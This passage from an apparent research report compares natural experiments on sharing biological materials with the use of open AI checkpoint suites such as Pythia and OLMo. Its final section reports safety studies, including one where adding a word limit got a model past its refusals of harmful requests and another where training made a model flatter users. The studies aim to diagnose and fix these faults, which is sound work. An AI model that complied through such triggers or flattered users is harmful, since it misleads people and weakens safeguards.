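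A single history cannot show how much each condition contributed. In the 1910s the fly group had its standard animal, common project, customs and long-term grant all at once, and nobody can observe how it would have done without one of them. Stock centres and databases may also be a result of progress as much as a cause, because successful fields attract the money to build them. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, makes the causes even harder to separate because it funded several model organisms at about the same time.

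Kohler admits that the fly group was peculiar and asks whether anyone can generalise from it. The grant kept Morgan and his students together for thirty years, and for almost twenty-five no rival group of similar size and talent appeared to make sharing risky. He answers that historians learn most from differences between communities. Researchers on other genetic organisms set up similar exchanges, while the standard mammals used in medical research are usually sold. Where only one competitor can win, as in the hunt for a new vitamin or virus, researchers become secretive, and molecular biologists became less open as patents grew lucrative. These comparisons support his view that people share when they have plenty and hoard when there is a single prize, but he mentions them in passing, without measurements, and the fields differ in many other ways. A stronger test would need cases in which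 access to an organism changed while the organism and the research questions stayed the same.

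## Natural experiments on sharing research materials

Economists have studied two natural experiments, in which outside circumstances changed access to some research materials but not to similar ones. In the early 1980s, and again in 1994, several collections of cells for cancer research moved from the laboratories that had kept them to a large public repository because of budget troubles and a change of job. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) persuaded DuPont to relax its patent terms on some kinds of engineered mice, while the terms for other kinds stayed the same.

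Both studies measure later research by counting citations to the paper that first described each cell line or mouse. Biologists who use the material normally cite that paper.

### Difference-in-differences

A simple comparison of citations could mislead in two ways. Repositories tend to receive important materials, so the papers describing those materials would be cited more anyway. Most papers are also cited less as they age, which could hide a real benefit. Difference-in-differences addresses both problems by comparing how citations to two groups of papers change over time. In this invented example, the cells described in paper A move to a repository, while those in paper B, published in the same journal and year, stay where they were.

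| | Citations a year before the move | Citations a year after | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| Paper B | 5 | 3 | 0.6 |

If Paper A's citations had fallen at B's rate, it would have had 10 × 0.6 = 6 citations a year after the move. It had 9, so the estimated effect of the move is 9/6 − 1, or 50 per cent. Looking at A alone would make the move seem slightly harmful, because A lost a tenth of its citations. Comparing the two papers only after the move would exaggerate the benefit, since A then had three times as many citations as B but had twice as many to begin with.

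This is right only if A would have faded like B without the change. Nobody can observe that directly, but researchers can check whether the two groups followed similar paths before the change. Real studies apply the same reasoning to many papers at once and adjust for each paper's age and the calendar year.

### Cells that moved to a resource centre

Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), the world's largest biological resource centre. These centres do for cells and microbes roughly what stock centres do for flies and worms. ATCC took over one collection each from the Salk Institute and Sloan-Kettering, two research institutes with funding problems. It acquired part of a third when the cell biologist Adi Gazdar left the National Cancer Institute for a post in Texas. Furman and Stern linked these materials to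 108 papers, matched each with a closely related paper from the same journal and year, and tracked citations to all 216 from 1970 to 2001.

Other laboratories could already get these cells before the move, without patents or formal transfer agreements standing in the way, so the move only changed who checked, stored and shipped them. ATCC tests the identity of what it receives, supplies every researcher on the same terms and keeps materials that nobody currently wants. For example, it held a microbe from Yellowstone's hot springs for more than 15 years before Kary Mullis used it to develop PCR, the standard method of copying DNA.

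After the move, citations rose by 57 to 135 per cent relative to the comparison papers, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. The range is wide because the estimate depends on the statistical model. The main model in the 2010 manuscript of *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* gives 125 per cent. Two other models give lower estimates, which are safer but still large. Furman and Stern worried that papers about these cells might age more slowly than others, and when they allowed for that, the estimate fell to 68 per cent. When they dropped the comparison papers and relied on differences in when each paper's cells had moved, it was about 60 per cent.

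The timing is also consistent with a real effect. Citations to the two groups did not clearly diverge in the nine years before the move, apart from a slight and uncertain rise two or three years before it. The gain was about 40 per cent just after the move and more than 125 per cent ten years later. Furman and Stern could not tell how much of this growth came from ATCC preserving the cells and how much came from papers that would have been cited for longer anyway.

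### Certification and access

Furman and Stern offer two explanations for the gain. Certification gives researchers reason to trust that a vial is correctly labeled, and access makes the vial easier or cheaper to get. Certification matters a great deal in cell biology because laboratories published years of cancer research on the wrong cells. Dozens of supposedly different cell lines turned out to be contaminated with HeLa cells, which all descend from one patient, Henrietta Lacks.

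If certification matters, it should help most where readers have least reason to trust the original work. Citations to papers in lesser-known journals rose by 116 per cent, against 70 per cent for leading journals, but in the manuscript the difference is only weakly significant (p = 0.10). Furman and Stern also found that citations from papers spanning several subjects rose by more than 150 per cent, while those from single-subject papers fell. They argue that a mislabelled cell line does more harm to a complicated project. The pattern could also be an effect of access, if people outside the original specialty had not known whom to ask for the cells.

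The number of institutions citing a paper for the first time each year nearly doubled after the move, which is more direct evidence for access. In an earlier working paper (Furman and Stern, 2006), the gain was smaller for materials that ATCC sold at higher prices, as expected if cost put people off. Papers by authors outside the United States gained more. Furman and Stern attribute this to certification, but American laboratories may also have found it harder to get cells from abroad.

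The study cannot show how much of the gain came from each of the two, because ATCC provided both at once and its catalogue also made the cells easier to find. This matters for anyone who wants to copy only part of what a resource centre does.

Furman and Stern also estimated what the extra citations cost. They assumed ATCC spent $10,000 to take in a material, the top of the range in an international survey. An ordinary university biology paper gets about 14.3 citations in its first five years, so a 68 per cent gain adds 9.7, at about $1,030 each. Funding new research cost about $2,890 per citation at the cheapest estimate they could find. For the 108 papers whose cells had moved, which scientists cited far more often, the resource centre was more than ten times cheaper per citation than new research. This rough calculation treats one more citation to an old paper as worth the same as a citation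 to a new discovery, but it suggests that funders were spending too little on looking after existing materials.

### Mice that became cheaper to use

In the second case, the main obstacles were legal. By the 1990s DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of engineering mice. Onco inserts genes that make the animals prone to cancer and other diseases, and Cre-lox switches off genes in chosen tissues. A university that wanted a licence had to report its progress to DuPont every year, limit the sharing of mice between laboratories and promise DuPont a share of the revenue from any product. The University of Utah held a patent on a third method, which makes "knock-out" mice by deleting genes, but never enforced it.

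The NIH reached an agreement with DuPont on Cre-lox in 1998 and on Onco in 1999. Academic researchers could then get the mice by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used the agreements to test how openness affects later research. It linked 2,171 mice to the papers that first described them, all from 1987 to 1998. Only 28 were Cre-lox mice and 102 were Onco mice. The comparison group was 1,895 knock-out mice and 146 mice with natural mutations, for which the rules had not changed.

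Murray and colleagues found that the agreements brought in new researchers and led to more varied research. They also found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, although economists often fear that weaker patent rights will discourage inventors. Most of the extra citations came from people who had not cited the mouse before. The 2009 draft of *Of Mice and Academics* gives the sizes of these effects:

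| Citations to Cre-lox and Onco papers, relative to the comparison group | Change in the 2009 draft |
|---|---|
| All citations | +30% |
| First three years after a two-year transition | +22% |
| Later years | +43% |
| By senior authors new to that mouse | +38% |
| By senior authors who had cited it before | +13%, not statistically significant |
| Keywords new to research on that mouse | +26% |
| Keywords already in use | −7%, not statistically significant |

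An indexing service assigned the keywords, so researchers could not make their work look novel by choosing fashionable terms. Murray and colleagues found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the agreements, but there were so few Cre-lox and Onco mice that they could have missed a modest trend.

They explain the variety with a simple model of academic research. Suppose that a scientist on a project has probability α of wanting to take its obvious next step, and otherwise works on something else. If the project is open, a scientist from another field may learn of the neglected step and take it up, with probability φ. The chance that somebody takes the step rises from α to

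α + (1 − α)φ

With α = 0.6 and φ = 0.25, it rises from 60 to 70 per cent. High entry costs keep φ low because few people will pay for a licence to try an idea that may lead nowhere. A laboratory that already has the mouse, however, can carry on with its usual work.

The two agreements had different effects, probably because they removed different obstacles. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and after 1998 citations to them from basic research journals more than doubled, while citations from applied journals did not change. Laboratories could already get Onco mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a mouse supplier, but risked a lawsuit if they used them without a licence, especially in applied work. After 1999 citations to Onco mice rose by 57 per cent in applied journals and did not rise significantly in basic ones. Some legal risk remained. Blaug, Chien and Shuster report in *Managing innovation*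 that the free terms covered only basic research without direct commercial benefit, and that DuPont continued to make aggressive licensing demands on universities.

The Cre-lox result also partly reflects a change in supply. No open repository had stocked the mice before 1998. Russo's *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* reported at the time that a separate agreement let the Jackson Laboratory breed and distribute them. Without a supplier ready to ship the animals, the change in patent terms might have achieved much less.

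### Applying the results to checkpoints

Anyone can use Pythia without negotiating, as with the knock-out mice in the comparison group. If the mouse result carries over, most of the benefit from openness should have come when EleutherAI published the suite, and simpler legal terms would now add little. The gain might be larger if a company released the training record of a previously closed model. But the reassuring finding about new mice is a poor guide to how companies would respond, because academics who make mice for their own research have different motives from companies that sell access to their models.

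Legal permission is only part of φ, however. Someone from another field also has to hear about a promising question and have the resources for a first attempt. A researcher who downloads Pythia still needs computing power and time to learn how the files work. So even with free files, research could remain narrow and repetitive, as Murray and colleagues associate with restricted mice.

The ATCC result is more relevant to suites that are already open, because those cells were available before they moved. Its lesson on certification applies differently to checkpoints, because copying can contaminate a cell line but not a file. Errors can still enter when the developer makes or labels the file, and every copy then has the same error. EleutherAI retrained Pythia after finding inconsistent settings, and users have since found faults in other published checkpoints. To certify a suite, somebody other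 than its developer would have to load each checkpoint, confirm that it performs as it should at that step, and check that the published data order matches the one used in training. These checks would increase use only if doubts about the files are keeping researchers away, and neither study can show whether they are.

The probes, test sets, retrained checkpoints and deliberately flawed models that suite users produce are probably the closest match to the cells that moved to ATCC. Small groups make these materials, describe them in a paper and maintain them for as long as they have time. A central collection that tested, documented and preserved them would do much the same job as ATCC. ATCC's effect seems to have been larger for papers in lesser-known journals, so groups without an established reputation might gain the most.

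The two studies don't justify expecting a rise of 57 to 135 per cent from such a collection. Neither concerns software or AI models. Nearly all the materials transferred to ATCC arrived in the early 1980s, before biologists could search a catalogue online, and the papers associated with them were already unusually popular. AI researchers can find most public files with a web search, so a catalogue would probably add less.

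Citations are an imperfect measure of use. Furman and Stern argue that they work fairly well in biology, where papers are short and authors seldom cite a material they did not use. They also checked whether researchers had just switched which paper they cited. Citations to closely related papers by the same authors rose by about 75 per cent, when switching should have reduced them. Better labelling can also make existing use more visible. Piekniewska, Anderson and colleagues found that authors identified stock-centre organisms mainly by nickname until the centres asked them to use standard identifiers. Within several years, about 85 per cent of mentions were traceable. ATCC's catalogue named a paper for each material, so some of the extra citations may have come from people who would have used the cells anyway. In AI, an author can also cite Pythia simply as an example of an open model, without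 using it.

Researchers who cite the original mouse paper may not have read one another's work. These studies are therefore stronger evidence on whether more people would use a material than on whether their findings would build on one another.

A similar study of checkpoints would need a developer that published a model's final weights first and its training record a year or two later, for reasons unrelated to the model's popularity. Economists could then compare research on that model with research on similar models whose training records stayed closed. It would be better to count papers that load an intermediate checkpoint or search the training data than to count citations. It would also be better to record separately how many papers reuse another group's tests.

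## Counts of papers and downloads

Analysts have measured the use of open models by reading published papers and by adding up downloads from Hugging Face. Both kinds of data suggest that many people use Pythia, but they don't show how many of those people study AI safety, load any checkpoint other than the final one, or build on one another's results.

### Papers that needed a model's weights

*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, examines what researchers do with open-weight models that they could not do through a company's interface. It covers eight model families: GPT-2, Llama-2, Llama-3, Falcon, Mistral, Qwen, Qwen-1.5 and Phi-3. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles searched titles and abstracts for each family's name and took up to 100 of its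 most cited papers, 557 in all. They kept the 258 papers from which they could quote a passage showing that the research required the weights.

The table gives the share of those papers that used the weights in each way. Many papers used them in more than one way, so the shares add up to more than 100 per cent. The last column is a judgement about what a checkpoint suite could contribute, and does not come from the CSET study.

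| Use of the weights | Share of papers | What earlier checkpoints could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning for a task or subject | 67% | A choice of starting points in training |
| Examining weights or internal activity | 27% | When an internal structure formed |
| Compressing the model | 27% | Little |
| Other modifications | 16% | Depends on the modification |
| Continuing pretraining on new text | 8% | A start before the learning rate has fallen |
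| Combining models | 8% | Several versions of one model to merge |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Nothing |

For comparison, Miller and colleagues read papers that used the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 3, and found that researchers did almost nothing with the models except prompt them. Open weights clearly let researchers do more. Some of the work with open weights was on safety. In one study, researchers edited layers of Llama-2 and Mistral to help the models resist jailbreak prompts.

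The study cannot show how many people use checkpoint suites, because neither Pythia nor OLMo is among the eight families. To qualify, a family normally had to include one of Hugging Face's 100 most downloaded models and appear at least four times on a performance leaderboard. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that these rules leave out weaker models that researchers value for their training data or intermediate checkpoints. They also note that none of the eight families has open pretraining data, so researchers using them could not have searched it for the source of a behaviour. The study therefore describes what researchers do when they have only the final weights, not whether they would have worked differently with a full training record.

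Searching for papers by model name can be unreliable. Of the 100 papers that named Mistral in the title or abstract, 66 needed its weights, compared with only 12 for Falcon. In the rest, the authors only prompted the model or mentioned it in passing. The search also misses papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract. For example, a safety paper that tests several models could easily mention Pythia only in its methods section.

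### Citations, and the size of models that scientists use

Citation counts also overstate how much models are used. In *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 foundation models, which are large pretrained models that can be adapted to many tasks. They sorted about 1.4 million citations into background mentions, unchanged use and customisation, such as fine-tuning, and counted the last two as adoption. They found that citations overstated adoption by 160 per cent over the past five years.

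Counting citations would give 260 papers for every 100 that adopted a model. If the same ratio held for Pythia, about 38 per cent of the papers citing it would have used it. But Pythia's ratio could be quite different, because vision models accounted for 62 per cent of the adoption that Trišović and colleagues measured, and people outside AI research have little reason to cite Pythia. Even an exact count of adoption would not separate authors who loaded an intermediate checkpoint, such as step 3,000, from those who loaded only the finished model.

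Trišović and colleagues also compared the models scientists adopt with the models developers build. In 2015 the mean adopted model was 5.4 times larger than the mean model built that year. By 2024 the mean model built was 6.9 times larger than the mean model adopted, and nearly three-quarters of adopted models had fewer than a billion parameters. In every field, the typical adopted model was also at least three years older than the paper that used it, and in physics the average gap was six years.

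Pythia is neither unusually small nor unusually old by these standards, so size and age alone have not kept scientists away from models like it. The comparison is less helpful for safety research. A biologist who uses a small vision model to outline cells only needs it to do that well, but safety researchers study the model itself, and a small one may not have the fault they want to study.

Researchers may also gain citations by choosing larger models. Since 2020, papers that used a model ten times larger have received about 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for field and year. This is only a correlation, and groups with more money may both afford larger models and attract more readers for other reasons.

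### Downloads of Pythia and Olmo

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks downloads of about 1,500 open language models. By March 2026, people and programs had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942.1 million times and Meta's Llama models 476 million times. In February, 69 per cent of the new fine-tuned and adapted models uploaded to Hugging Face were based on Qwen. Ai2's models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026.

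In the same data, Pythia has surprisingly many downloads for a suite that EleutherAI built for research. By May 23, 2026, its 160M model had 13.4 million downloads, which put it eighth among models with fewer than a billion parameters, just ahead of Hugging Face's SmolLM2-135M. The most downloaded model in that group, Qwen3-0.6B, had 108 million.

Hugging Face also shows how many times each repository (the online folder that holds a model's files) was downloaded in the previous month. The Pythia figures below come from the collection page for the extra training runs by van der Wal and colleagues. The Olmo figures come from copies of the model cards for Ai2's *Olmo-3-1025-7B* and *Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct*.

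| Repository | Downloads in the previous month | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, original run | 2.85 million | Late July 2026 |
| Pythia 70M, original run | 577,000 | Late July 2026 |
| Pythia 410M, original run | 329,000 | Late July 2026 |
| 45 Pythia reruns with new seeds, five sizes | About 58,000 in total | Late July 2026 |
| Six more reruns of Pythia 160M | 51,000 to 65,000 each | Late July 2026 |
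| Olmo 3 7B, base model | 56,041 | February 2026 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, assistant | 54,095 | August 2026 |

In each of the six extra reruns of the 160M model, van der Wal and colleagues changed either the data order or the starting weights, but not both, so that researchers could separate their effects.

The original Pythia 160M run alone had about 50 times as many downloads as the 45 reruns combined, which would let people check whether a result was due to chance. People may well prefer the original runs, but download counts are too crude to show this.

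### What Hugging Face counts as a download

According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts a download whenever someone requests a particular file, usually config.json, a short description of the model's structure. A request for only the file's metadata also counts. A program can therefore register a download without fetching any weights. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which discusses an earlier version of the ATOM data, calls downloads "a very noisy metric" but also the best one available.

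Software tests are one source of noise in download counts, because developers often set them up to load a small model whenever someone changes the code. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models, whose tests download OPT-125M, a model few people otherwise use. Pythia 160M is about the same size, and similar tests may account for much of its download total.

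Research papers cannot account for most of the downloads. *Start Making Sense(s)*, which uses the suite more heavily than many studies, tested most Pythia sizes at 20 checkpoints each. If every study loaded the 160M model 20 times, it would take more than 140,000 studies to produce one month's downloads, or 14,000 if each study repeated everything ten times.

Longpre and colleagues used Hugging Face's full records to remove some of this noise. They counted at most one download per user, per model, per day. In their main analysis, they also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's release, because automatic requests make up much of the traffic to older models. That rule makes sense for tracking which new models are popular, but it would exclude all research use of Pythia after its first year. Those later years matter because a shared research model should become more useful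 as earlier results accumulate for researchers to build on.

They also found that the share of downloads going to models with published training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. Most people who download models are not safety researchers, so the change is better evidence about the market for open models than about what safety researchers do.

### Checkpoints hidden in the totals

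The totals also combine finished models with earlier checkpoints. EleutherAI keeps all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model in one repository, and the model's page shows a single download count for them. According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, rerunning a model from a local copy doesn't add to the count, but fetching a new version does. One researcher who loads all 154 checkpoints once therefore adds about as many downloads as 154 people who each load only the finished model.

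Four of the six extra reruns of Pythia 160M have between 50,700 and 51,900 downloads each, while most of the other reruns have between 1,000 and 2,000. People choosing models independently would be unlikely to produce such similar totals. A single group could have produced them by repeatedly running a program over every checkpoint, since 51,000 downloads is about 330 passes through 154 checkpoints. If so, very few people made heavy use of the intermediate checkpoints, though an unrelated automatic process could have left the same pattern.

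The monthly figures are also unstable. The collection page lists 2,600 downloads for the first rerun of the 160M model, while a copy of the model's own page, EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1*, lists 21,831. The repository gets so little traffic that a single experiment with many downloads could account for the difference.

Olmo's download figures are slightly more informative, because Ai2 keeps the version from each post-training stage in a separate repository. Comparing the repositories' totals would give a rough idea of interest in each stage, but not of how many people load checkpoints from within a stage. The 32B assistant has few such checkpoints, because a fault in saving them left Ai2 with only the last few from reinforcement learning.

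Hugging Face could probably count downloads of each version of a model, since its servers have to identify which version to send. But Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* describes a dashboard for paying publishers that breaks downloads down by repository. A breakdown by version would show whether people download Pythia's intermediate checkpoints at all, but not whether those people work on safety.

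Download counts can also understate use. Unity, a University of Massachusetts computing cluster, keeps a shared copy of Pythia in eight sizes, which its staff downloaded in April 2025, according to Unity's *Pythia* page. Researchers on the cluster can use that copy for years without adding to Hugging Face's count. Large totals are reasonable evidence that Pythia is well known and easy to obtain, but small differences between totals mean very little.

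### Steady use in studies of learning

Papers that describe their methods are better evidence that researchers use the checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* followed Pythia models through training to find when they learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used 27 checkpoints from each of six Pythia sizes, from 70M to 12B, and compared them with Olmo 3. But according to its abstract, most existing studies of language acquisition in these models concentrate on fully trained ones. If most safety researchers also look only at finished models, they may be doing much the same as researchers in related fields.

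Dahiya and Blondin (2026) extended the suite in *pythia-160m-seed42-dense* by training another copy of Pythia 160M. They released just over 100 checkpoints from the first 10,000 steps, compared with 21 from EleutherAI's original run. From step 2,000, their copy and EleutherAI's version trained on deduplicated text had nearly the same loss on text they had not trained on, differing by at most 0.056. At step 1,000 the difference was 0.287, so findings about the earliest steps may not carry over from one run to the other.

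Dahiya and Blondin's work is the kind of extension that makes research cumulative, but it would barely affect Pythia's download total because their copy has its own repository and download count. Hugging Face lists models derived from Pythia, including 220 fine-tuned versions of the 70M model, but the list cannot show whether anyone later used them in research.

### The missing count

The most useful number would be the share of relevant safety papers that load an intermediate checkpoint, which none of these studies measured. A few people could measure it within months by combining CSET's close reading with Trišović and colleagues' distinction between mentioning a model and using it.

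Anyone counting papers would need to select them by research question, regardless of the model used. A search for "Pythia" would miss papers that could have used the suite but don't mention it. It would also include physics papers, because Pythia is also the name of a program for simulating particle collisions. It would be better to gather safety papers from 2023 onwards from a fixed list of conferences, preprint categories and research forums. Two readers would then judge, with the names of the models hidden, whether a training record could help to answer each paper's question. A paper about when a behaviour arose, for example, would qualify.

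The readers would then draw a random sample of the qualifying papers and record everything that each one did:

| Category | What the authors did | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| No suite | Used other models, or trained their own | Methods section |
| Mention only | Cited a suite without running it | Text around the citation |
| Finished model | Loaded only the final weights | Code that names no version |
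| Stages | Compared, for example, a base model with its assistant | Names of the models |
| Checkpoints | Loaded versions from within a stage | Version names such as "step3000" |
| Data | Searched the training text or traced a behaviour to it | Methods section and code |
| Retraining | Resumed training from a checkpoint | Training scripts |

As in the CSET study, each label would need a supporting quotation, or a line of code. If a paper names a model but not the version, readers should mark it as unclear and ask its authors which version they used. For papers whose authors trained their own models, readers should also record whether an existing suite would have worked, since these are the clearest possible cases of underuse.

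The sample need not be enormous. If a share p of n randomly chosen papers loads a checkpoint, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 10 per cent of 400 sampled papers use the suites, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way, which is precise enough to tell rare use from common use.

A language model could do a first reading, but people would have to check its labels. Trišović and colleagues found that uncorrected labels from leading language models overstated adoption by 22 per cent and customisation, which is much less common, by 124 per cent. Rare categories are especially vulnerable to this kind of error. Suppose that a classifier recognises a share s of the papers that load a checkpoint and wrongly flags a share f of those that don't. The share it reports, q, is then

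q = sp + f(1 − p)

If a classifier correctly flags 90 per cent of the relevant papers (s = 0.9) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest (f = 0.05), it will report a true share of 5 per cent as 9.25 per cent, nearly double, but a true share of 40 per cent as 39 per cent, which is almost right. Readers who check enough papers by hand to estimate s and f can then estimate the true share, p, from the reported share, q, using p = (q − f) / (s − f).

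To find out whether studies build on one another, the readers would also record whether each paper reused another group's prompts, probes, datasets or altered checkpoints, and whether it repeated an earlier finding on a different seed or suite. Citations could suggest which papers to check, but someone would have to read those papers to tell whether they reused earlier work or only mentioned it.

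The same readers should apply these rules to papers on how language models learn grammar and meaning. If 5 per cent of the relevant safety papers load intermediate checkpoints, that would look like underuse compared with 40 per cent of similar language papers, but much less so compared with 8 per cent. The results for 2026 should be separate, because safety work on Olmo's training records grew that year and an average since 2023 would hide the change. Miller and colleagues have published their list of papers and their labels on GitHub, so a new team could test its rules on those papers first.

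## Safety studies that used open training records

Without such a count, individual studies are the best evidence of what safety researchers can do with an open training record. Most date from 2026 and use either Olmo or Tülu 3, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that Ai2 post-trained on published data. The earliest is a 2023 experiment on Pythia.

### Changing the pronouns in Pythia's training text

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in the paper that introduced Pythia, tested whether a model's gender bias depends on how often masculine and feminine pronouns appear in its training text. They took models of 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters back to a checkpoint about 21 billion tokens before the end of training, changed the masculine pronouns in the remaining text to feminine ones, and resumed training. The altered text made up the last 7 per cent of the run. For the 1.4B model, they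 also tried altering the last 21 per cent.

The study measured bias with two tests. CrowS-Pairs pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one and scores how often a model gives the more stereotyped sentence the higher probability. WinoBias tests which pronoun a model links to an occupation. Bias fell on both tests at every model size, most clearly in the larger models. On WinoBias, the 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one. The models' general ability to predict text barely changed.

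The original Pythia run served as a control, since it had the same starting checkpoint and the same text apart from the pronouns. The experiment is therefore much better evidence of a cause than a correlation between data and bias would be. But there was only one altered run per size and length, so we don't know how much the effect would vary by chance, and CrowS-Pairs is an unreliable measure. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* reports that Pythia 1B scores 0.58 on the gender pairs at step 0, when its weights are random, although a model with no preference should score about 0.5. On race and colour, its score drops from 0.44 to 0.26 by step 64 and is back at 0.44 by step 256. The difference between the altered and original runs is therefore more informative than either score alone.

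### How preference training weakened refusals

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri and published by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an unintended behavior in OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training (DPO), the model refused harmful requests. Afterwards, it still refused most plain requests of this kind, but often complied if the user added an instruction about format. For example, it refused all 100 times when asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95 times out of 100 when the prompt also set a 50-word limit.

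Ai2 had published the data for this stage, about 378,000 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri ran texts through the model from just before DPO and recorded its average internal activity, h, as a list of numbers. For 150 prompts that revealed the fault, they calculated the average change

v = mean of [h(answer after DPO) − h(answer before DPO)]

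and for each training pair i, the difference

dᵢ = h(accepted answer) − h(rejected answer)

They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between v and dᵢ, which is high when a pair pushes the model in the direction it actually changed. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with the request and the rejected one refused. Many of these requests were for crude or explicit stories.

They then checked the ranking by repeating DPO on edited data. When they removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, or 8 per cent of the data, harmful answers to 120 real users' prompts fell by 63 per cent. Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78 per cent but slightly reduced mathematics performance. The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models, and dropping every pair that involved the four models ranked worst cut harmful answers by 84 per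 cent. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four, so the 84 per cent reduction depends on choosing the right models to drop.

Once the method was set up, ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 in computing time, compared with $320 for an established gradient-based method and $500 for a language model judge. The experiment needed both the data and the checkpoint from before DPO, because each correction had to start from the same point as the original training.

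Other researchers found a similar pattern in Olmo 3. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve versions of the 7B model gave unsafe answers on two standard tests:

| Olmo 3 7B version | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Conversational model after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Conversational model, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
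| Reasoning model after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Reasoning model, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

SFT produced most of the improvement, but DPO then raised the rate for both models. Reinforcement learning, the final stage, reversed some of that increase on SORRY-Bench, but neither finished model was as safe as the conversational model was after SFT.

DPO made the models worse in some respects, but it also had a safety benefit. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested Olmo 3.1 32B with prompts that included examples of an assistant answering harmless requests. After SFT, the model was more likely to answer a harmful request when the prompt included more of these examples. After DPO, the number of examples made no measurable difference. A developer who skipped DPO would lose this protection, which is a reason to look for the specific preference pairs that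 do harm.

### Reading the data before training on it

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) later tried, in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, to predict what a model would learn from preference data before training it on that data. They used Dolci, Ai2's post-training data for Olmo 3, which includes about 260,000 preference pairs. To make the predictions, they split a model's internal activity into features, as Xu and colleagues did with Pythia, grouped related features, and calculated how much more each group appeared in accepted answers than in rejected ones. Then they trained Llama 3.1 8B on the data and compared the predictions with how its answers had changed.

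The predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in how much the groups changed (R² = 0.9). Predictions about particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Both figures come from prompts taken from Dolci, so they don't measure how well the method predicts a model's behaviour on requests unlike its training data.

The method also found faults that few people would think to test for. After DPO, the model flattered users who sent it nonsensical physics theories. General sycophancy tests would have missed this, because the model's score on them hardly changed. The model also invented web links when users asked for help with sensitive topics, and it was more likely to write stories in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

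To prevent a fault, Bhalla and colleagues tried subtracting a penalty from the reward that training uses:

r′ = r − λs

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. With the sign reversed, the same method strengthens a behaviour. It gave the most consistent improvement in refusals across two Llama and two Olmo models, while keeping much of DPO's gain in general ability. The team had less success with the narrower faults, and of four that they tried to correct, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable reduction.

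Ai2 (2026) credits this work to Olmo's checkpoints and training recipes as well as its data. The Olmo experiments used those checkpoints and recipes, but the main prediction test used a Llama model whose pretraining data Meta has not released. Open preference data can evidently be useful without the rest of a checkpoint suite.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced strange behaviour back to its source. Their search program, SURF, generates prompts with various features, scores the answers for a chosen fault and builds new prompts from the features that scored highest. A second program, TURF, finds the 1,000 training answers most similar to a faulty one and counts the features their prompts share.

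Tülu 3 tended to answer formally worded questions with code, even when they had nothing to do with programming. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85 per cent of those uses are in one coding dataset. Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. About 250 training examples had taught it to reject false claims of the same form, such as the premise of a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. When the team trained new versions with fewer of these examples, or with true claims added, those versions made fewer mistaken denials. SURF found similar faults in Claude, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, but the team could not trace them to their source because the companies had not published the training data.

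*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to predict changes in a model's general priorities. It ranked the values of Olmo 3 7B at every training stage, using 43,960 questions that each set two of 265 values against each other. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. Part of this change may reflect how readily the model refuses, because for many values the test counts a refusal as the strongest possible support. The team therefore wrote a second version of the test without refusals.

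The method's predictions from the training data were usually better than chance, but the team calls the results "somewhat inconclusive". In one failure, the method predicted a safer model because the accepted answers in a dataset were safer than the rejected ones. The model became less safe, probably because even the accepted answers were worse than those it would have given on its own. The team also points out that data attribution will always rank some training example as the most influential and another as the strongest influence in the opposite direction, so a ranking does not explain why the model changed in one direction rather than the other.

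### When filtering changes very little

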